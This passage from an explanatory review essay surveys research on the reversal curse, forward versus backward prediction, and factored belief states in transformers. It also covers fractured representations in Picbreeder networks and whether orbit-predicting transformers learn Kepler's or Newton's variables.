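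In *Reversal Blessing*, a later paper, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) separated the direction of reading from the direction of calculation. They trained networks with two billion weights on products of numbers with up to four digits, then tested them on multiple-choice questions with four options. With equations of the form m × n = p, the left-to-right network chose correctly 99.8% of the time and the right-to-left network 59.7%. With equations of the form p = m × n, the right-to-left network scored 100% and the left-to-right network 97.8%. Both times, the network that read the factors before the product scored higher, though only slightly in the second case. Predicting the factors from the product is harder partly because some products can be factored in several ways, as 12 can be 3 × 4 or 2 × 6, an ambiguity that the prime data set does not have.

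### Sparse rules with dense inverses

Ordinary text contains few products of primes, so Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for a more general reason why one direction might be harder. They used strings in which a list of bits *x* determines a second list *y*, and each bit of *y* is the sum of some bits of *x*, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. A matrix records which bits to add. Here is a small example, with the rule on the left and its inverse on the right:

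```
y from x        x from y

1 0 0 0         1 0 0 0
1 1 0 0         1 1 0 0
0 1 1 0         1 1 1 0
0 0 1 1         1 1 1 1
```

The last row of the left matrix means y₄ = x₃ + x₄, and the last row of the right matrix means x₄ = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄. Each bit of *y* depends on at most two bits of *x*, but recovering x₄ takes all four bits of *y*. The left matrix is sparser, meaning that more of its entries are zero. It has 7 ones, while its inverse has 10. With 25 bits, the same pattern has 49 ones and its inverse has 325. The reversed garden model needed an extra arrow for a similar reason.

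Inverses of sparse matrices are usually denser, and Papadopoulos and colleagues confirmed this for random matrices of this kind. They also found that networks learned sparser matrices better. Counting ones somewhat exaggerates the difficulty of predicting backwards, because a backward network that already has x₄ can find x₃ from y₄ and x₄ alone. In another test, they trained forward and backward networks on a sparse rule, changed a few entries of its matrix, and trained the networks briefly on the new rule. The forward network adapted better after six changes, with a loss of 0.367 compared with 0.387 for the backward network, but after two changes the difference was within the margin of error.

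This explains why one direction can be harder to predict, but not why it should be the backward direction in every language. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that people can teach each other a change to a language only if it is simple in the forward direction, so languages evolve to be easier to predict forwards. They did not test this idea on real languages.

The network's architecture may also contribute. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, paired random strings so that five different strings led to the same partner. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, had an excess loss of 0.91 nats when predicting the partner and 2.07 when predicting one of the five strings. The second figure excludes the ln 5 that even a perfect predictor would lose. The gap of 1.16 nats shrank to 0.22 in a simpler network that predicts all the characters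 at once, and to 0.06 in a transformer already trained on text. With one-to-one pairs there was no gap, but this is weak evidence because the transformer had learned those pairs badly in both directions.

### Facts that a model retrieves in only one direction

In these experiments, a separate network learned each direction. The difference between directions is larger when a network learns in one direction and has to answer in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the training sentences put the name first, the model gave the right description for a name 50% of the time, but never the right name for a description. It gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. When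 the description came first, the model gave the right name for a description 97% of the time, but almost never the right description for a name. Rewording the training sentences didn't help, and neither did adding other facts in both orders.

When the prompt contains "A is B", a model such as GPT-4 can easily infer that B is A. The failure occurs when the model has to recall the fact from its weights.

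Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a parent correctly 79% of the time, for example Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. Given those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. The researchers treat this result as tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. Still, it shows why "anti-causal" would be the wrong word for the reversal curse. Parents are among the causes of their children, yet GPT-4 did better going from child to parent, probably because texts about celebrities usually mention the celebrity first.

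Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, explain the problem by the order of prediction. For a text of two tokens, ordinary training increases

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁)

and p(x₁ | x₂) does not appear in it. A perfect model of the two terms does determine the missing probability, by Bayes' theorem. To use the theorem, however, someone would have to go through every possible name, ask the model how probable the description is after each, and compare the results. Nothing in training makes the network do this in a single pass. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified network, in which training on forward facts alone leaves the weights for the reverse association at zero.

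Kitouni and colleagues tested this explanation with made-up pairs of keys and values. Ordinary training gave 100% accuracy from key to value and 0% from value to key. Adding copies with all the tokens reversed did not help, because this also reversed the tokens within each name. Hiding a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and training the model to predict them gave 100% accuracy in both directions. On facts from Wikipedia, the same method reached only 11% forwards and 8% backwards, compared with 14% and 4% for ordinary training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, instead proposed reversing the training text but keeping names intact.

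A remedy for the reversal curse can also lead a model to infer reversals that are false. "Alice likes Bob" does not imply that Bob likes Alice, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that swapping A and B does not always give a valid inverse. In one of Kitouni and colleagues' tests, a model trained on swapped names without any marker for the swap made this kind of error 44% of the time.

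Even when a remedy works, the model may not have connected the two directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two training methods that hide tokens. Models trained with either method answered some or all of the reverse questions, but accuracy fell to 0% on all three data sets tested if training never required the model to predict the name. The activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart. With one of the methods, a linear probe couldn't tell whether a step between activations led from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two separate entries, though the probe could have missed a nonlinear link. If they are right, correcting an error in one direction may leave it in place in the other.

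### Models trained backwards

If prediction order determines which questions a model can answer, a model trained backwards should have the opposite strengths. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained backward models with two and seven billion weights, along with forward models of the same design. Given the last sentence of a story, the backward models write what came before it. At seven billion weights, the backward model answered 39% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 57% for the forward model, and solved 1% of programming problems, compared with 13%.

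Yin and colleagues say that their backward model resolves the reversal curse, but they show only one example, in which the model is given "is the author of Harry Potter" and supplies "J.K. Rowling". This is the same order in which a backward model is trained, predicting the start of a sentence from its end. We expect it to fail when asked what J.K. Rowling wrote, a question that a forward model can easily answer.

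Models that predict text from right to left do better on some tests. Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained models with two and eight billion weights in both directions and compared them on 11 multiple-choice tests. The right-to-left models had about 2% higher training loss, in line with the earlier results on text, but did better on four of the tests in every version of the experiment. At eight billion weights, they scored 32% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 25% for the left-to-right models. They did much worse on some other tests, for example scoring 49% compared with 72% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text.

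These wins are partly due to how the researchers scored the answers. They rated each option by p(answer | question), adjusted for length, for the left-to-right models, and by p(question | answer) for the right-to-left models. If "dog" is the right answer, a left-to-right model may give part of its probability to "puppy", which lowers the score of "dog". The right-to-left score avoids this because the model predicts the same question for every option, and the score doesn't depend on how common each answer is. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also propose that the direction with less uncertainty tends to win, and their estimates support this on all but two of the tests.

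### Whether the model knows the fact

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguish between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model encodes a fact if it can supply the fact after reading the original text that leads up to it. It knows the fact only if it can answer questions about it in both directions and in different wordings. They tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Strong models such as GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but did not know between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer immediately.

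The reversal curse was much milder here than for invented facts. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when the question reversed it. Many of these facts probably occur in both orders in the training data. When the model could reason before answering, the gap shrank from nine percentage points to two. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models.

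Calderon and colleagues take the multiple-choice result to mean that the models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a model could pass this test with a forward association alone. For example, if the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options, the model can go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. Reasoning may help in the same way, if the model lists some bands and checks each one forwards. This would be the same strategy as guessing causes and testing them with a causal model.

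A model that can retrieve a fact in only one direction has an association that leads from one cue to one answer. Saying that it knows the fact is too strong, but saying that it doesn't is also wrong. If GPT-4 names Mary Lee Pfeiffer when asked for Tom Cruise's mother, that is evidence only of what it produces after his name, not after hers. A probe has the same limitation, since it could find the mother in the activations that follow the son's name but no trace of the son in those that follow the mother's. To support the claim that the model knows the fact, a researcher has to ask in both directions, without listing the possible answers or letting the model search for them.

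## Sequences generated by several hidden processes

In the garden, an observer looks at the ground once and infers what happened that day. When hidden causes change over time and produce a sequence of symbols, the observer has to revise the inference after each symbol. A network that predicts the next symbol has the same task. If several hidden processes run at once, the network can track every possible combination of their states, or track each process separately.

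### Belief states

A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random among a fixed set of states and emits a symbol at each step. We see the symbols but not the states. Suppose the machine has two states, A and B. From A, it always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B, it either emits a 1 and stays in B or emits a 0 and returns to A, with equal probability.

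A 0 therefore means that the machine is now in A. If a 1 follows, the machine is in A or B with probability 1/2 each. Four next steps are then equally likely: A to A, A to B, B to B and B to A. Another 1 rules out the step from B to A, and two of the remaining three steps end in B, so the probability of B is 2/3. After a third 1 it is 3/4, and after *n* ones it is n/(n + 1).

These probabilities are the observer's belief state. The belief state contains everything about the past that helps to predict the future, so two pasts that lead to the same belief state also lead to the same predictions. For example, the probability that the next symbol is 0 is half the probability of B. Networks trained on Othello games or city routes can go further and merge states that merely permit the same next step. Although the machine has only two states, the observer can have infinitely many beliefs, which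 lie on a line from "certainly A" to "certainly B". With three hidden states, the beliefs lie in a triangle, and specifying a belief takes two numbers.

The states produce the symbols, so inferring the state from the symbols goes against the causal direction, while predicting the next symbol from the state follows it. Any good predictor of these sequences has to do the equivalent of both.

Now suppose that two such machines run independently and we see a single token for each pair of symbols. The machines have four joint states (AA, AB, BA and BB), so a joint belief takes three numbers. A factored belief takes two, one for each machine. It loses no information, because the probability of AB is the first machine's probability of A times the second machine's probability of B. The difference grows quickly with the number of machines. For ten machines with three states each, a joint belief takes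 59,048 numbers and a factored one takes 20.

### Five processes in 433 tokens

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trained network represents several hidden processes with one joint belief or with a factored one, which tracks each process separately. They ran five independent processes side by side. Three were hidden Markov models, each with three states and three symbols. The other two each had four symbols and an unusual kind of hidden state. Each process takes two numbers to track. Each combination of five symbols became one of 432 tokens, and a start-of-sequence marker made 433. Nothing in the data indicated which tokens shared a symbol, or that there were five processes. A joint belief about the five takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, and a factored one takes 5 × 2 = 10.

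Linear probes recovered the beliefs about all five processes from the activations of a small transformer. This result could not show whether the transformer represented the processes separately or jointly, because linear probes would also recover these beliefs from a joint representation. The probability that one process is in a given state is the sum of the probabilities of all the joint states that include it, and a linear probe can compute that sum.

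Shai and colleagues therefore counted how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation in the activations. A joint representation would need 135 directions and a factored one 10. The network started at about 100 and settled at 11. It had only 120 activations at each position in a layer, too few for a full joint representation, but networks with 480 gave the same result. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, also used about 10 directions, though larger ones used somewhat more.

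The network also represented the processes in largely separate dimensions. When Shai and colleagues varied one process and held the other four fixed, the activations moved mainly in two dimensions. The dimensions for the individual processes added up to 14, while all five together occupied 12, so they overlapped only slightly. This separation was already present in the network's first step, which converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists varied in about 12 dimensions, the number needed to separately record three symbols with three possible values each and two with four.

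In another experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged the processes in a chain, so that the symbols of earlier processes changed the behavior of later ones. The network again used about 10 dimensions. A factored belief still loses no information, because each token reveals all five symbols, and once we know these, our uncertainty about one process is independent of our uncertainty about the others. We therefore can't tell from the number of dimensions whether the processes influence one another, or in which direction.

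Working out the direction takes a different kind of analysis. In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) develop a theory for splitting one large model of a process into smaller connected modules. If one module receives signals from another, its past outputs should not depend on signals that have yet to arrive. Boyd and colleagues measure violations of this rule, which they call "acausality", and look for the connections between modules that minimize it.

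### Independent processes and correlated beliefs

Shai and colleagues then made the factored form inadequate by passing the tokens through a noisy channel that replaced some of them with random ones, at rates from 0.1% to 50%. The five processes ran as before and still did not influence one another.

A simpler case shows how the noise affects an observer's beliefs. Someone tosses two fair coins out of our sight and reports both results. 80% of the time, the person reports the actual results. Otherwise, they report one of the four possible pairs, picked at random. If we hear "heads, heads", the probability of two heads is 0.85 (0.8 plus a quarter of 0.2), and each of the other three pairs has a probability of 0.05. Each coin taken alone is heads with probability 0.9. A factored belief consists of only these two probabilities, so it puts the probability of two heads at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 instead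 of 0.85.

The error is larger if we then learn that the first coin landed on tails. The report must have been random, so the second coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, but the factored belief still gives heads a probability of 0.9. The coins themselves are still independent, but our beliefs about them are correlated because we don't know whether to trust the report. Rain and the sprinkler became dependent in a similar way once we saw the wet ground.

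At every noise level, the networks' activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% noise, they stayed close to the factored form. With 10% or more, they later expanded into more dimensions and recovered some of the information that the factored form leaves out. Even with 50% noise, they ended up closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

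The early networks had a separate representation for each process. These representations matched the causal parts of the generator but departed from correct inference, in which beliefs about the parts are correlated. This is evidence that networks tend to find economical representations, not that they learn anti-causally. The joint and factored forms both infer hidden states from symbols, so they do not differ in causal direction.

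It is harder to say how strong this tendency is. Shai and colleagues describe the factored form as an attractor, and argue that a network that only minimized loss would not stop there first. However, training proceeds in small steps and often makes the largest improvements first. In the coin example, a factored belief raises the probability of two heads from 0.25 to 0.81, and a joint belief adds only 0.04 more. The networks might therefore learn the factored part first because it improves their predictions most, whether or not they are biased toward fewer dimensions. The experiments also measured how the activations are arranged but did not overwrite any of them. Overwriting them could test whether later layers use each set of dimensions to predict the matching process.

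In other tasks, factoring a belief makes it much less accurate. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (Schwarcz, 2026) studies hidden variables that jointly determine what an observer sees, as the season and the time of day determine how light it is outside. "Factorization regret" measures how far an observer's beliefs about one variable are from the correct ones if the observer updates each variable separately. Recurrent networks with all their weights trained became as accurate as the correct joint beliefs. Echo state networks, in which the internal weights stay random and only the output is trained, leveled off at exactly the accuracy of separate updating, and in some runs they became confident in wrong answers. Schwarcz trained both kinds to match the joint beliefs directly, so the experiment shows what the networks can represent, not what they would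 learn by predicting tokens.

### Hidden states that do not fit on a finite list

The two unusual processes among the five are called Bloch Walks. No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate a Bloch Walk, but it is easy to predict. Everything that matters about the past fits into the position of a point in a disk of radius 1, with coordinates *x* and *z*. With the settings from the five-process experiment, the probabilities of the four symbols are

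P(0) = 0.25 + 0.15z
P(1) = 0.25 − 0.15z
P(2) = 0.25 + 0.15x
P(3) = 0.25 − 0.15x

The point moves after every symbol. After a 0, for example, the new coordinates are

new z = (0.15 + 0.25z) / P(0)
new x = −0.2x / P(0)

After a 2, the same rule applies with *x* and *z* swapped. The point starts at the center, where each of the four symbols has a probability of 0.25. A 0 moves it to *z* = 0.6, which raises the probability of another 0 to 0.34. If a 2 comes next, the point moves to *x* = 0.6 and *z* = −0.48, and the probability of a 0 falls to about 0.18.

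The coordinates can be negative, so they are not probabilities of hidden states. No finite list of hidden states can replace them. Each state in such a list would predict the future in its own way and so correspond to a point in the disk. A belief would be a weighted average of these points, so all beliefs would lie inside a polygon with the states at its corners. But a polygon inside a disk always leaves gaps near the edge, and the moving point eventually enters them. Adding more states makes the gaps smaller but does not close them.

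The Bloch Walk gets its name from physics. A single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, could generate the process, and the disk is a slice through the set of a qubit's possible states. The data are ordinary sequences of symbols, and the networks run on ordinary computers. The networks can handle the process because activations are nearly continuous numbers, and two of them can hold *x* and *z* directly.

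Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and several kinds of recurrent network on two processes, Bloch Walk and Moon. Even a finite quantum memory cannot generate Moon, although a similar rule that uses only a few numbers can predict it. They call Moon's belief states "post-quantum". For both processes, they fitted a linear map from the activations to the belief states and checked whether it preserved the angles between them. The fit was almost perfect, with an R² of at least 0.99.

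Repeating the test with an ordinary hidden Markov model, which approximates each process by remembering the last three symbols, gave an R² of only 0.42 to 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for Moon. A poor fit like this is evidence only against the network representing the particular variables that were probed for. The network tracks the process closely in other coordinates, so a researcher who probed only for these classical hidden states might wrongly conclude that it had at best a crude world model.

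Even the successful probe doesn't identify the mechanism that produced the data. As Riechers and colleagues point out, many different mechanisms can generate the same sequences, and the arrangement of the belief states depends only on the sequences. Either a qubit or a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states could have generated the Bloch Walk, and the training data would be the same either way. Finding the disk in the network's activations shows which pasts call for similar predictions.

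### Two networks that draw the same skull

In these experiments, networks found compact and well-separated representations by learning to predict. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that good performance does not guarantee such representations. Their main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Each picture is the output of a small neural network that receives the position of a pixel and returns its color. Random mutations changed the networks, and users often followed whatever looked interesting, since the site had no set goal.

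Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network that draws the skull into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then took a second network with the same layers but random weights and trained it by gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error. It learned to draw an effectively identical skull, matching the evolved network's output at every pixel. The generating process is completely known here, because it is the evolved network itself.

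Each neuron's activations across all the pixels form a picture, as the output does. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and distinct neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the skull become symmetric only in the output layer.

Kumar and colleagues also changed individual weights. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. Changing a weight in the trained network distorts the skull in ways that have no such meaning. The published examples are hand-picked to show both networks at their best, but the full set is online.

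The trained network has a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle the same regularity, such as symmetry, and entangled because features that should vary independently interfere with each other. The evolved network comes close to the opposite, a "unified factored representation". The fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that standard training toward a fixed objective tends to produce the fractured, entangled kind, including in large models.

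*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) expresses the hypothesis in causal terms, as the claim that two representations can agree on all observations but disagree under intervention. Changing a weight is one such intervention. The trained network's intermediate variables differ from those of the process that generated the picture, just as the partial sum *y* + *z* never occurs in a process that adds *x* and *y* first. Both networks compute color from position, so the trained network does not reverse any causal direction.

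One objection is that individual neurons may be the wrong units to look at. The activations could be well organized along directions that cut across neurons, as a factored belief can be. Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions of variation instead of single neurons, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganized, and the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways. These checks weaken the objection, but they don't cover every alignment map that a causal abstraction test might use.

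It is also unclear how far results from a network trained on a single picture apply to large models. The network is trained on every pixel it will have to color, so using symmetry would not make it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might lead a network to a unified representation. Their evidence from language models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but got the total wrong for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got both right, but Kumar and colleagues note that this doesn't show whether its internal organization had improved or only its coverage.

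In a direct reply to Kumar and colleagues, Shai and colleagues say that their results give "reason for representational optimism". The two sets of results are compatible, because tracking five processes separately saves 232 dimensions, while a single picture offers no comparable saving. Shai and colleagues also measured what the activations represent, whereas Kumar and colleagues looked at how a network builds up its output. A network could keep its beliefs about five processes apart and still compute them with many separate rules.

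Whether standard training produces fractured representations also depends on how the network is built and trained. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organized solutions for Picbreeder images, but only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the activations of the main network, and rewarded the main network for being easy to compress. This produced more regular patterns inside a network trained to draw a butterfly. It also helped a transformer learn division modulo 97, in which only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. Such transformers typically memorize the training examples long before they can solve new ones. Adding the second network cut the training steps needed to solve new ones by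 a factor of about 12.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) tests whether a network's internal organization affects how much it forgets when it learns something new. In the simplest experiment, networks computed the absolute value function, |x|, whose graph is a symmetric V. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained them on positive inputs only, first to make the V slightly steeper or flatter and then to restore it. Networks built by hand to use the same weights for both sides kept the negative side largely intact, while ordinary trained networks lost much more of it. The hand-built networks lost this advantage when the new slope was too far from the old one.

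A unified representation can still be the wrong one. Lehman and Stanley point out that between −1 and 1, |x| matches one section of a wave that zigzags up and down forever. A network could represent either pattern compactly and fit data from that range perfectly, but the two patterns have different values at x = 2.

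## Planetary orbits predicted without a law of gravity

Planetary orbits also have two compact descriptions. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described their shape and timing, and Isaac Newton later explained both by gravity. Either description is enough to predict where a planet will be next week, but only Newton's includes the cause of its motion.

### Fitting an ellipse or computing a force

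Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. If we place the sun at the origin, every point (x, y) of the orbit satisfies

r = c − ax − by

where r is the distance from the sun and a, b and c are constants for that orbit. Three past positions are enough to find the constants, and further positions average out errors. The timing comes from another of Kepler's laws, that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. We measure the area swept during the last time step, then move the planet along the ellipse until it has swept the same area again. This requires no forces or masses.

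Newton's method uses the acceleration toward the sun, GM/r², where M is the sun's mass and G is a constant. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it toward the sun. Suppose GM = 1, a planet circles the sun at distance 1, and each step lasts 0.2. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), where its acceleration is (−1, 0). The formula gives its next position as (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals.

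Both methods predict the future from the past, so neither is anti-causal, but they use different variables. In a solar system, the force changes the planet's velocity from moment to moment, and the ellipse is the result. If a collision slowed the planet, Newton's method would work again as soon as it had two positions from after the collision, while a fit to all the past positions would mix points from two different ellipses.

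### Accurate orbits and nonsensical forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had a star and up to ten planets. The network received their positions at intervals of a week or six months, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins, and predicted the next positions. On new solar systems, its R², the share of variation the predictions account for, was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

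Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, or trained it further, to output the force on a planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, then ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits the predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

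For comparison, an "oracle" received the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which may be too strong. The five samples were random points from one test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If no short formula fits the predictions well, the search can easily return a different bad formula each time. It is safer to conclude only that the predictions follow no simple law.

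The test also involves the planet's mass, which the orbits barely reveal. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a light planet and a heavier one that start at the same place with the same velocity follow almost the same path. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network two known forces from each test orbit, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal both masses. For this network, the search returned m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong.

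In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the path of a planet and 10 of 450 force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other values were poor, although such models are trained on a great deal of text about physics.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that a Newtonian network should learn easily. Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes described so far, it does not read anything from the activations. It examines what the network learns from small amounts of new data:

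1. Choose a world model to test for. Here, its state consists of six numbers, for the relative position, the relative velocity and the two masses.
2. Invent 100 quantities, each a random weighted sum of the six numbers, and calculate each quantity for 100 example sequences. This gives 100 small data sets.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each data set.
4. Let every copy predict its quantity for the same 2,000 new inputs.
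5. For each pair of inputs, calculate how much the predictions differ, averaged over the copies.
6. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the six numbers directly.
7. Group the pairs by how much the oracle's predictions differ, and plot the network's average difference for each group.

Write m_D(x) for the prediction on input x after fine-tuning on data set D. The similarity of two inputs x and x′ is then

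I(x, x′) = −average over D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²

A hundred examples leave many possible functions open, so a learner's predictions on new inputs depend on its inductive bias. If two planets are in nearly the same state, all 100 invented quantities have nearly the same values for both. A learner that relies on the state will therefore treat the two planets alike, whichever data set it received. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, the plot follows a 45-degree line. The orbital network's plot was far from this line. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones. (Vafa and colleagues also found weak inductive biases in networks trained on Othello.)

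Vafa and colleagues tested extrapolation because a network's activations may contain several descriptions of the state at once, and an ordinary probe can't show which one the network will rely on when it learns something new.

The orbital version of the test depends on how we describe the state, however. Given the star's mass, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it, and vice versa, so the two descriptions contain the same information. But a simple weighted sum of positions and velocities becomes a complicated function of the ellipse and the planet's place on it. A network could track the complete state in Kepler's terms and still do badly on this test. A bad result is evidence against a bias toward Newton's variables, but it doesn't show that the network has only a collection of unrelated shortcuts.

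### Reading forces without changing the network

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbital experiment and attributed the failure to fine-tuning. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to its activations to predict the force. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's output correlated with the true force at 0.91. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network had done part of the calculation. When they instead fine-tuned all the weights, the correlation was 0.05, and for Jupiter it was about −0.9, as if the sun repelled the planet.

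Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the weights most in the later layers. Individual neurons there became less correlated with the planet's speed and distance from the star, but their correlation with mass did not fall. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow data, since every example in their copy of the fine-tuning set had a star of the same mass. This explanation fits the experiment on our solar system better than the experiment with the five formulas, for which Vafa and colleagues used thousands of systems with different stars.

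The evidence for a law of gravity inside the network is weaker than the correlation suggests. The probe's estimates were off by about 25% on average. For Venus the correlation was only about 0.4, and for Uranus the estimated size of the force was off by about 70%. The best formula from a symbolic regression contained the term 0.1/r² but also a leftover sine term, and two simpler candidates had no 1/r² term.

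The two results are compatible. Internò and colleagues found information about force in the activations, and Vafa and colleagues found that the network did not use it when learning a new task from a few examples. This can happen if fine-tuning erases the information.

### Bins and context length

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the network's design, starting with the 7,000 bins. When each bin is a token, the network starts with a separate random list of numbers for each one, so it has to learn from the orbits which bins are neighbors. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the learned lists with an R² of only about 0.86. When Liu and colleagues passed the points of a circular orbit through the resulting map, the circle became a fuzzy cloud.

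In small experiments with a point that swings back and forth, they measured how the map depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to this formula, twice as many bins require about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins helped much more than making the lists longer.

Liu and colleagues argue that a network needs a good map to calculate distances, and therefore gravity. But a linear probe of the first step could miss a map that is not encoded linearly, and later layers could improve a poor one. The original network's predictions were very accurate, and Internò and colleagues found that force became easier to read linearly in deeper layers.

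The network can also take the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked worse. Liu and colleagues attributed this to small errors that accumulate when a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. When they added random noise to the past positions during training, the network learned to tolerate such errors and predicted more accurately than networks with bins at every amount of data they tried.

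These networks still did not always encode Newton's variables. When a network could use the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it could use only the last two positions, they recovered the force with about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Between these lengths, the networks became steadily more Keplerian as the context grew. Liu and colleagues had tried a context of two because Newton's method needs only the current position and the previous one.

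Part of the short-context result could follow from accurate prediction alone. If we rearrange Newton's formula, the acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

If a network's activations contain its prediction and the last two positions in linear form, a linear probe can estimate the force, regardless of how the network made the prediction. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because this estimate is poor close to the sun, where the forces are largest.

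### What different tests would show about the Keplerian network

The long-context network predicted orbits more accurately than the short-context one, so a researcher who compared only accuracy would have preferred it. Probing only for force would have given an R² of about 0.9, which is easy to mistake for evidence of Newton's law. Only the comparison with the ellipse probe suggests that the network is Keplerian, and a researcher would have to think of Kepler's variables before making that comparison. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks. It would probably have shown a weak bias toward Newton's state without identifying the ellipse as the alternative.

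None of these experiments tested whether the networks use the variables that the probes found. An interchange intervention could do so. Take the planet at (1, 0) from the earlier example, and copy in the force from a quarter of an orbit later, when the planet is at (0, 1) and its acceleration is (0, −1). If the network uses Newton's method, its prediction should change from (0.980, 0.199) to

(2 − 0.980, 0.199 − 0.04) = (1.020, 0.159)

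If the network only continues the ellipse, replacing the activations should not change its prediction, even if a probe can decode the force from them. Copying in activations that represent the shape of another planet's orbit would change the prediction.

*JEPA-Anything* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found one of Kepler's laws in a network trained by a different method, which was to predict its own internal description of simulated orbits. The network's internal variables contained frequencies that scale as the size of the orbit raised to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 of Kepler's third law. Newton's law of gravity implies this relation, but finding it in a network is not evidence that the network computes forces.

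### A limit of prediction or of the network's design

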